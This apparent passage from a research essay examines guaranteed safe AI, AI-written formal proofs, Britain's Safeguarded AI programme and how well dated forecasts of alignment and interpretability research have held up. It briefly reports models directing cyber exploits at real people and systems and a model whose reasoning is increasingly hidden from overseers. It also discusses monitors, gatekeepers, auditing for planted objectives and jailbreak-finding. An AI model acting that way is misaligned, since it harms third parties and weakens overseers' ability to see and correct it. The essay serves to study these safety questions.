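If x is at most 30, then x′ is at most 27 + 3 = 30, so a room that starts within the limit stays within it. The verifier only has to check this argument. Nobody needs to look inside the network, because the argument holds whatever the AI system does with the heater.

If the room has a large window, and sunshine and people can add 2 degrees an hour, the difference can rise towards 40. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the guarantee doesn't hold for this room because the world model is wrong.

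An AI system that runs a power grid needs far more of each component. Dalrymple and colleagues want its world model to err on the side of caution where it can't describe every relevant effect exactly. The model must also handle both risks with known odds and risks that nobody can assign odds to. "At most 1 degree" is a simple way to handle the second kind, since it gives a range without probabilities.

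The specification is also hard to write, because a rule that the system must never harm a person needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed some, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither idea is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or definitions of harm made for one setting. They also want collective deliberation to set the acceptable level of risk, so part of the work is political.

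They would accept a verifier that produces a proof, a sound upper limit on the probability of harm or, failing both, an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable with enough computation. The verifier is the component most like existing software verification.

Proponents of this work cite the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is encouraging about models in general, but bridge engineers had a narrow question and many collapses to learn from. Calibrating a model of AI catastrophe the same way would require catastrophes to happen first.

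### Does the world model just move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and likes formal verification. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Given that, Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked on the threats directly, by listing what worries them and asking why each thing would or wouldn't happen.

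A simple inequality shows how much this matters. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to ε if the world model is right, and the model has a probability δ of being wrong in a way that matters. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

Better proofs can reduce ε to one in a billion, but if δ is 1 percent, the guarantee still allows about a 1 percent chance of failure. No proof about the model can reduce δ. Reducing it takes experiments, expert judgement and a record of accurate predictions from the model.

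The objection is correct, but it also applies to the alternative, a list of threats, which can leave one out and comes with no proof about the threats it includes. Writing the assumptions down as mathematics at least gives critics something specific to dispute, and it allows the system to check the assumptions while it runs. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model, and backup controllers that can take over. In the warm room, a thermometer could show the temperature rising faster than the model allows in time for a backup controller to switch off the heater, but monitoring helps much less when the first sign of a mistake is the disaster itself.

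Biology is the critics' best example. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that each product is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. A machine could more easily prove that a sequence matches nothing on a list of known pathogens, which would be useful but wouldn't protect against new pathogens.

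### Designing things so that proofs are easy

Andrew Dickson raised a related objection in a 2024 essay. He argued that proofs work on symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that we do have such rules for everyday physics, and that engineers already use formal models derived from them.

Other participants in the exchange doubted that this helps much. According to one, an expert who knew only the fundamental laws could not predict how water freezes under pressure and would have to measure it. Engineers mostly rely on measured rules that hold in one setting, and add a safety margin for whatever the rules leave out. The sceptics seem right, since knowing the laws of particle physics does almost nothing to reduce δ for a hospital.

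Omohundro's better reply was that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because we can design systems to be provable. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever finish, but a programmer can still write a program that obviously finishes. Similarly, if the heater can add 5 degrees an hour, the room could exceed its limit, and a guarantee would require a proof that the network turns the heater down in time. Choosing a heater that can add only 2 degrees an hour replaces that proof with one line of arithmetic.

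Proving that a program is safe in the world would also require redesigning the systems it interacts with. One commenter pointed out that a program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It would be much harder to prove that no series of innocent-looking requests from the program will trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because that proof would need a model of every machine the program might contact. Omohundro would make the database provable as well, but that protects people only where the new systems are in use, and Omohundro conceded that the transition might involve "great hardship and loss of life".

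Omohundro also narrowed the goal during the exchange, describing the focus as protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI rather than proving that an AI system would behave safely. This goal is much closer to what proofs can already do, but it is a partial solution because a dangerous system could act outside the protected infrastructure.

Hatfield-Dodds has two further doubts about relying on verified programs in place of general AI. Hand-checkable software won't match machine learning at the tasks where learning works best, so developers will keep using networks for those. And a system that only gives advice is easy to turn into an agent, because a user can repeatedly ask it which action to take next and connect its answers to a robot. Verifying the network itself runs into the scale gap, and tools that treat the network's rounded numbers as exact can reach conclusions that don't apply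 to the network as it runs in practice.

### What software proofs used to cost

Verifying an ordinary program avoids most of the trouble with world models. The program's immediate surroundings are a chip and an operating system that people built to written designs, so a verifier can start from a nearly complete description of them. Even so, proofs about software were extremely laborious until recently.

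CompCert, a compiler whose first version dates from 2005, translates C programs into machine code and has a proof that the machine code behaves as the original program specifies. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. Other accounts give 6 person-years and 100,000 lines, probably because the compiler kept growing.

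The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers proved that the code does what its specification describes. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C. That is about 435 lines of verified code per person per year, and few companies would pay for it.

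The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to find out whether verified software could protect real machines. Professional attackers targeted vehicles running seL4 and other verified components, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and Ammann reports that those components withstood sustained attack. Because the test involved determined opponents, it is better evidence of usefulness than proofs alone. But HACMS didn't solve the problem of scale, because the effort of proving things grew too quickly with the size of the system.

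### The 123 libraries

That changed within about a year. Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean use a small trusted core to check every step of a proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that this makes proof-writing an ideal job for language models. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects any false step it produces and the model tries again.

In *lf-lean*, the formal-verification company Theorem had AI translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq into Lean, with proofs that the translations were correct. This took about two person-days of human work, against the company's estimate of 2.75 person-years by hand. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in September 2026. It worked largely on its own for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Omohundro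 wrote in 2024 that several experts expected AI to reach PhD level at theorem proving by 2026, which it did.

In October, Anthropic and Theorem applied the same ability to software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google already ran fuzz tests on these libraries. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of varied inputs and checks for crashes, but it can try only a sample of the possible inputs. Claude had to prove that the failure the test checks for could not happen for any input up to a set size.

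EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The guarantee applies to a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V, a type of chip, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model standing in for Linux. The project took a few weeks.

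This is a narrower property than seL4's. A photo library that turned every picture green would pass unless one of its assertions checked the colours. The proofs also don't cover multithreaded programs or functions that the tests never call. Some proofs apply only to code that Claude had first repaired.

Within those limits, the work clearly beat its baseline, fuzz testing. According to the Russian news report OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Maintainers need to find such bugs and would otherwise use fuzzing.

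The volume of proof is less informative, because it shows that proofs have become easy to write but not how much has been proved. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports output from Claude that would have taken 18,000 person-years at seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year. But OpenNET's figures work out at more than 30 lines of proof for every machine instruction, and a human expert would probably have found shorter proofs.

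Other teams quickly passed some of these limits. Eight days later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, a type of chip that is far more common and harder to model. In November, Google DeepMind applied formal verification to Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents verified its core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one conversations, not Signal's whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

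| Project | Property proved | Lines of proof | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2005 | Machine code behaves as the C program prescribes | 42,000 | Mistakes in the C program |
| seL4, 2009 | The kernel does what its specification describes | 200,000 | Faults in the hardware |
| 123 libraries, 2026 | Test programs don't crash on any input under 64 megabytes | 180 million | Wrong answers, multi-threaded use |
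| Signal, 2026 | Core cryptographic protections hold in the compiled code | More than 3 million | The rest of Signal's library |

Size is still an obstacle to verifying software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as safer choices, but predicts that even these will take a lot of resources. Large products have millions of lines, many of which deal with users and networks.

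### Bugs that the proofs didn't cover

Software proofs also rely on world models, but these models are small enough to overlook. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. The verified code was very solid, but testing still found two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification did not rule out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proof had assumed was sound as part of its model of the program's surroundings.

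In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Proofs about compiled code remove the need to trust the compiler, but they still depend on the descriptions of the chip and of Linux being accurate. When verification took years, peer review and the authors' reputations gave some assurance that the properties were worth proving. Keles thinks AI may have multiplied the volume of "verified" software a thousandfold, and reviewers can't keep up.

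Keles also compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, which has a clear job that an engineer can write down. The user interface is like the seat, and no formula defines a comfortable seat. Most of what people want from an AI assistant is similarly hard to define with a formula.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs have become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of work and so has an interest in the claim, but other work from 2026 supports it. Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from fuzz tests that other people had already written. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib is correct, using the published standard for the format as the specification, but no such document exists for running a hospital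 safely.

### ARIA's £59 million bet

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has spent two years trying to build all of guaranteed safe AI, not just the proofs. Its Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 with £59 million and David Dalrymple as director, and ends in late 2027. Planners had to decide in advance how much each part needed, so the budget implies an estimate of how far each part was from practical use. We can now compare some of those estimates with what happened.

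Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to use that demonstration to help build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that allows actions when they come with an adequate guarantee.

ARIA divided the work into three strands, each with its own steps:

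- **Scaffolding:** develop a mathematical language for world models and specifications, then the software to write them and check proofs. A £14.2 million call for the software side opened in February 2025, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.
- **Machine learning:** pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months on detailed proposals, then give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the AI capabilities that the gatekeeper needed.
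- **Applications:** prepare uses in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, then fund a second phase to deploy them. Nine teams began this work in April 2025, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced.

ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand first. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. General-purpose models seemed likely to acquire many of the needed skills soon without ARIA's help. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that the programme would probably choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" They did, and the £18 million went to the scaffolding strand, now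 called tooling.

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its applications work on physical systems early in 2026, though the existing teams could finish their work. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, the plan had relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper would have been an attractive way to use such AI safely. Companies released capable models anyway, and ARIA now considers the hypothesis falsified.

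Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple staying on as an adviser, and published the new thesis in May. The thesis says that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely", so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA told applicants that AI had already helped to expose serious flaws in well-defended systems, including one that let an attacker crash machines remotely just by connecting to them. Dalrymple also favoured cybersecurity because information technology gives quicker feedback than physical infrastructure. The precedent was HACMS, led by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive.

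ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call, described in the funding pages of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, funds teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles while a separate red team attacks it. Each team can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The red team makes this a good design because it can find faults in the specification and the assumptions as well as in the code.

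### How good were the estimates?

Dalrymple's decision to stop the machine-learning strand looks right so far. Within a year, general-purpose models from Anthropic and Google DeepMind were writing proofs far beyond what anyone had attempted by hand. A specialised effort started in late 2025 would have struggled to keep up. The original plan had set aside about 30 percent of its budget for a problem that others were about to solve, even though its planners knew the agenda as well as anyone.

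They deserve credit for noticing early, though the evidence covers only part of what they cancelled. A gatekeeper also needs AI that can build accurate world models and help people say what they want. Proofs about compression libraries don't show that AI can do either yet.

The case for new tooling is harder to judge. Ammann argues that today's proof software suits human users and needs rebuilding for large numbers of AI agents. But Claude wrote 180 million lines in Rocq, which dates from the 1980s, so old tools evidently weren't much of an obstacle to verifying software. They may become an obstacle for physical systems, where a model has to combine continuous motion, chance and neural networks. The thesis lists a common mathematical language for such models as something that still needs to be created, and compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, which underlies most modern databases.

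Work on applications also showed how much groundwork modelling takes. To study the supply of medicines, an ARIA team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply chain, and identified the most promising uses. The team is now building and testing these with industrial partners. Faster proof-writing would have saved it very little of the interviewing and modelling.

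Dropping the gatekeeper was a different kind of correction, because the programme had assumed that governments and companies would agree to use the result, and the mathematics hadn't become harder. Better research can make such an agreement easier to reach, but it can't bring one about. An estimate that leaves out this agreement may treat a method as ready for use when nobody will adopt it.

### One agenda, several distances

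It makes little sense to give guaranteed safe AI a single distance. If nobody can use a guarantee until all of its parts exist, the total work is roughly

D = D(proofs) + D(world models) + D(specifications).

Suppose, for illustration, that these once stood at 50, 30 and 20 researcher-years. If AI cuts the proof work fiftyfold, from 50 researcher-years to 1, the total falls from 100 to 51. Eliminating the remaining proof work would save only one more researcher-year. The fiftyfold reduction in proof work therefore roughly halves the work for the whole agenda, far short of bringing it fifty times closer.

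For secure software, proofs were most of the work, because the chip and the operating system already had descriptions and the fuzz tests already contained a specification. Now that proofs are easier to produce, verified secure software is much closer to practical use. For a power grid, proofs were a smaller share of the work. For "this AI system will not cause a catastrophe", nobody has a usable world model or an agreed specification, so the easier proofs of 2026 have hardly changed the estimate of how far away such a guarantee is.

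AI will surely help with modelling, by drafting models and finding cases where a specification permits something its author didn't intend. But proof-writing had an unusual advantage, because a checker can establish within moments whether a proof is valid, and developers can use that result to train the next AI system. Developers can only find out whether a model of a supply chain is accurate by comparing it with the real supply chain, and people still have to argue out how much risk is acceptable.

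This suggests that the methods should next become practical where mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. Ammann's list of future targets follows roughly that order, from concurrent software and computer hardware to embedded devices, then energy, transport and medical equipment. ARIA has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, and its decision will depend partly on how far the methods have spread beyond cybersecurity by then.

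## How accurate have forecasts of alignment research been?

ARIA's budget implied a forecast of how soon each strand of research would produce useful results, and the agency abandoned parts of that plan within two years. Very few people publish such forecasts with dates. Those who do include company heads, researchers writing on forums and traders on prediction markets. Most of their long-range dates are still in the future.

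### OpenAI's four years

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, its name for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superalignment in four years", or by July 2027. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then scale up that researcher's work with a lot of computing power. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

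OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. When he left, Leike complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Because OpenAI cut the effort short, we can't use this case to judge whether four years was a good estimate of how long the research would take. The case still matters to a funder who wants to know when results will arrive, because a forecast in calendar years has to allow for teams breaking up.

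Anthropic has since achieved part of what OpenAI planned. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models on its own to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. It improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. But better benchmark scores are far from a solution, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". With seven months left before OpenAI's deadline, nobody has convinced the machine-learning and safety community that the problem is solved, which was part of OpenAI's own test for success.

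### Amodei's goal and Amodei's bet

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also made a separate prediction, writing that he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will become a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems reliably in even very advanced systems.

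The two descriptions are similar, but the bet puts the date between 2030 and 2035, three to eight years after the 2027 goal. That makes 2027 look more like a target than a date Amodei expected to meet. The essay also gives a rough measure of the work left. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so Anthropic had found perhaps 3 percent of them.

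"By 2027" could mean the start of the year, now less than four weeks away, or the end. Anthropic uses interpretability in its audits, but nothing so far shows that it reliably detects most problems. On AuditBench, the test with planted behaviours, tools that read a model's internals often added little to ordinary conversation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for the evaluation group METR, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They found the company's evidence "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment.

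*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks and now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has recently spent much of its effort finding out why models misbehaved, including cases where they directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. This work is useful, but it differs from detecting problems beforehand. Detection is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of what an overseer needs to know is hidden in the network. Anthropic looks unlikely to reach its goal even by the end of 2027, though Amodei's longer bet could still succeed.

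### "Hold me to this"

Eric Ho runs Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools and research. In Sequoia Capital's mid-2025 podcast *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a host asked him whether and in what year people would confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights. Ho answered that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" and said to "hold me to this". He added that success might not look like a list of features and circuits, and could require a new idea of what a network's basic units are.

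That caveat has proved more accurate than the optimism around it. Ho described sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as having mostly resolved the problem of neurons that each represent several concepts. According to the 2026 blog essay *The Story So Far*, different teams' maps of the same model disagreed, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection at all. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) cite growing evidence that many concepts lie along curved surfaces in a network's activity, which can represent smoothly varying quantities, rather than along single directions, as SAE users often assume. Researchers are still revising the basic units in 2026, so they would have to progress very quickly to explain everything by 2028.

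### Researchers who revise their plans

In December 2021, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published a strategy called "The Plan" and followed it with yearly updates. The first version's two main steps were to clear up the basic confusions about what an agent is, then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. Wentworth gave this a better than even chance of working in time, with a median estimate of perhaps 10 to 15 years until human-level AI.

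This forecast is about whether the research will finish before AI arrives, so if AI arrives sooner than Wentworth expected, the chance of success should fall even if the research goes exactly as planned. In the 2022 update, Wentworth expected alignment researchers to converge on decoding the concepts inside neural networks, and later versions focused on the theory of how such concepts form. The updates are a useful record of how one careful person's priorities changed, but they are hard to score. The individual steps have no dates, so a reader in 2026 can't tell whether the first step is late.

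Neel Nanda's expectations for interpretability also changed, according to Wiblin, from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Such a change can leave the expected value about the same, but it implies lower odds of complete reverse-engineering. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned away from that goal, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

### Casper's ten predictions

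Stephen Casper, whose tiers of rigour rank interpretability results by usefulness, supplied the most complete set of forecasts. On 5 May 2024, Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might contain, with a probability for each. The paper came out later that month, and Casper graded the list the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). An item with probability p earned 1 − p points if it happened and lost p points if it didn't.

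| What the paper might contain | Probability | Happened? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging by eye whether features make sense | 99% | yes | +0.01 |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | no | −0.20 |
| Removing abilities the model didn't show while the SAE was trained | 20% | no | −0.20 |
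| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25% | no | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault absent from that data | 5% | no | −0.05 |
| Detecting unusual inputs without examples of them | 15% | no | −0.15 |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | no | −0.10 |
| Making arbitrary edits to the model's behaviour | 5% | no | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **3.74 expected** | **3** | **−0.74** |

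The rule is simpler than it looks. Let xᵢ be 1 if item i happened and 0 if it didn't. In both cases the item earns xᵢ − pᵢ, so the total is

Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ) = Σxᵢ − Σpᵢ = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

The score is the number of results achieved minus the number Casper expected. It shows whether the list as a whole was too hopeful, but not whether Casper knew which items were likely. Someone who had given each of the ten items a 30 percent chance would have expected three results, the number achieved, and scored a perfect zero without distinguishing the near-certain items from the unlikely ones.

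The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average of (xᵢ − pᵢ)², where lower is better. Casper's is 0.02 and the 30 percent forecaster's is 0.21. Casper was therefore very accurate on individual items, and a cutoff at 50 percent correctly separates the events that happened from those that didn't.

Casper concluded that the paper "underperformed expectations" and worried that Anthropic's interpretability research might be "safety washing", meaning work that makes a company look safe without making its models safer. The score only weakly supports this. If the items were independent, Casper's probabilities implied a 33 percent chance that none of the seven harder items would happen. The list also measured only practical usefulness. One reader replied that Anthropic had shown SAEs could work on a large commercial model, which outside researchers couldn't do, though they could do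 many of the other experiments.

A second test came a year later on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions. The market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* would resolve YES if anyone publicly achieved eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved NO after its creator had invited anyone to argue otherwise. That result was almost certain in advance, because YES needed five of the seven items that hadn't already happened, and Casper had expected only one of those seven from the original paper. We therefore can't tell from the NO whether researchers achieved four of the seven or none.

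### The second list

In October 2024 Casper made eight more predictions, about what the next SAE paper from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic would achieve. This time, a prediction counted as a success only if the SAE methods were competitive with the relevant baselines. Casper gave a 60 percent chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data, and between 10 and 20 percent to each of the others, which included finding new attacks and detecting anomalies. These probabilities add up to 1.65 expected successes.

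A DeepMind researcher objected that "the next paper" was a fragile test, because a team that achieved any one of the eight would probably publish it alone. The outcome therefore depended on how researchers divided their work into papers. The researcher recommended fixed dates instead. Casper accepted much of this and promised not to complain if the next paper did one thing really well.

The objection was correct, because the score depends on which paper counts as the next one. DeepMind's unsuccessful test of SAE probes on harmful requests, published in March 2025, achieved none of the eight and would score −1.65 by Casper's rule. Anthropic's auditing game, published the same month, would score little better, because its auditors only had to find the planted objective, not remove it.

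Casper's probabilities gave about a 13 percent chance of no successes on the second list, again assuming the items were independent. Combined with the 33 percent for the first list, that makes about a 4 percent chance that no hard item on either list would succeed. Items on the same list probably succeed or fail together, which would make that outcome more likely. Even so, this is some evidence that Casper, a persistent critic of the field, was too optimistic about SAEs.

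### What the markets measured

Prediction markets have dates and rules, but their titles can mislead. In December 2022 Nanda published 200 open problems in interpretability, and Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved at 14 percent. Under the market's rules, a problem counted if a shared list recorded existing work on it. This is a much weaker standard than being solved, since one inconclusive experiment would be enough. The list may also have missed work that nobody entered. It recorded existing work on 12 problems in July 2023 and 29 by the start of 2025. At that rate, the other 171 would take about 15 years to acquire any recorded work, but this projection has the same two limitations.

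The outcome of another market depends on the judgement of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk. Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* resolves YES if anyone finds a pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, because programs stored such facts long before 2006. Yudkowsky gives "being able to talk like a person" as an example of an ability whose explanation would count.

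The probability on Manifold was 38 percent in December 2024, and later readings were 26 percent and 20 percent. One of the market's biggest buyers of YES had argued that interpretability was about as hard as ordinary science, and that progress had been slow mainly because so few people had tried it. The same trader worried about the resolution rule, and thought the question would be flawed if it resolved NO even though researchers had come to understand language models completely.

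*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, July 2026) likens the small set of representations that Claude can report on to the consciously accessible part of human thought. But Dehaene and Naccache (2026), the neuroscientists who developed the underlying theory, cite versions of it from 1998 and 2001. On a plain reading of the rules, the workspace was already familiar in 2006, so it doesn't count as a discovery.

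The price therefore combines two questions:

P(YES) = P(someone finds a candidate) × P(Yudkowsky accepts it, given that someone does).

A price of 25 percent could reflect a 50 percent chance of a discovery and a 50 percent chance that Yudkowsky accepts it, or a 28 percent chance of a discovery and a 90 percent chance that he accepts it. These are very different views of the science. Yudkowsky had bet on NO, then sold all his shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. That removed a financial motive, but the decision still depends on his personal judgement.

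Leo Gao set up a prediction market on whether researchers will fully understand a model by 2028, to learn whether people think ambitious interpretability is a good research direction. One reader expected almost any success to rely heavily on AI assistance, and Gao replied that this would still count. That is fair for forecasting the date, but it means the price might rise because AI researchers have become faster, even if the work is no easier. Another reader doubted that anyone would succeed by 2028 but thought the ideas developed along the way would still help. If so, a low price is a poor reason to abandon the agenda.

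In September 2025, traders in the Manifold market *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via mechanistic interpretability* gave a 64 percent chance that some company would earn at least $10 million from interpretability in 2028. A company could earn that much from partial tools, so the traders could be right even if Ho's prediction fails.

### Dates, baselines and judges

Some forecasting questions can only resolve YES. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stays open until there is a general consensus that someone has fully explained the model. Because it can't resolve NO, traders have little reason to sell YES shares, and its price doesn't measure the chance of success by any particular year.

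A forecast needs a date, a baseline that the new method must beat, and a judge whom both sides accept in advance. Without a baseline, "reliably detect most model problems" could describe anything from a slight improvement on reading transcripts to near-certainty. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay about AI progress, sensibly interprets vague claims as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood them, rather than in the way that is easiest to defend in hindsight. By that standard, Ho's prediction requires something close to a complete explanation of a network, and a few useful tools in 2028 would not fulfill it.

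One recent goal comes close to meeting all these requirements. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to be as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such jailbreaks. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" because it already had a technical path in mind. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed the goal on 6 October. The weakness is that Anthropic itself assessed how the method compared with the bug bounty programme.

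| Forecast or goal | Made | Due | Baseline | Judge | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI solves the core problems of superalignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | none | research community | team ended May 2024 |
| Casper's ten items | May 2024 | Anthropic's next SAE paper | for most hard items | Casper | 3 happened, 3.74 expected |
| Amodei: interpretability detects most problems | April 2025 | "by 2027" | none | none | not shown |
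| Amodei: a true "MRI for AI" | April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | none | none | open |
| Ho: complete understanding | mid-2025 | 2028 | none | none | open |
| Anthropic: internal jailbreak-finding | February 2026 | January 2027 | bug bounty | Anthropic | completed October 2026 |

### Why there is no correction factor

The average ratio of actual to predicted time can't yet be used to correct future forecasts, because only one dated goal in the table belongs to a finished project. Anthropic allowed 316 days for a task and took 229, a ratio of 0.72. The other goals have no ratio, because OpenAI's team stopped and the rest are still open. Anthropic's result also doesn't imply that Ho's goal of completely understanding neural networks will be met early. Anthropic had a known path to a narrow goal, while Ho expects to need a new theory.

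A few more cases like these wouldn't settle much. If famous targets slipped only 55 percent of the time, five in a row would still slip about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five misses would therefore be consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly half to nearly all, and they wouldn't show how late the targets would be. The cases also aren't independent, because Amodei and Ho both drew confidence from the early success of SAEs, and Anthropic has invested in Goodfire.

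Money affects which dates people announce. When Ho named 2028 on a venture capital firm's podcast, the host joked that it was "just in time for your next round of funding". Amodei's essay was partly meant to persuade researchers and companies to put more into interpretability. A bold date helps to attract staff and investors, and missing it rarely does the speaker much harm. Interested parties may even announce success prematurely. Readers of *EIS XIII* pointed to letters in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British parliament and President Biden that recent advances had resolved the problem of opaque AI models. A partner at the firm and a signatory of the letter to Biden later admitted that this was false.

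The best-known forecasts are also a biased sample. People repeat OpenAI's forecast of four years and Ho's of 2028 because they were bold, while few outside the field will have heard that Anthropic met a jailbreak-finding goal three months early. A collection of memorable forecasts will therefore look worse than the field's ordinary planning. Companies create the opposite bias when they publicise the goals they meet and quietly drop the rest. Anthropic's roadmap partly avoids this because it archives goals that the company has substantially changed as well as those it has completed. Casper's lists avoid it more fully, since Casper published every item before knowing which would succeed.

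A funder can reasonably expect predicted dates for complete understanding to slip, given the incentives behind the predictions and how many researchers have already adopted less ambitious goals. We can't tell from these cases whether to double the predicted time or multiply it by ten.

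## Which signs show that an agenda has stalled?

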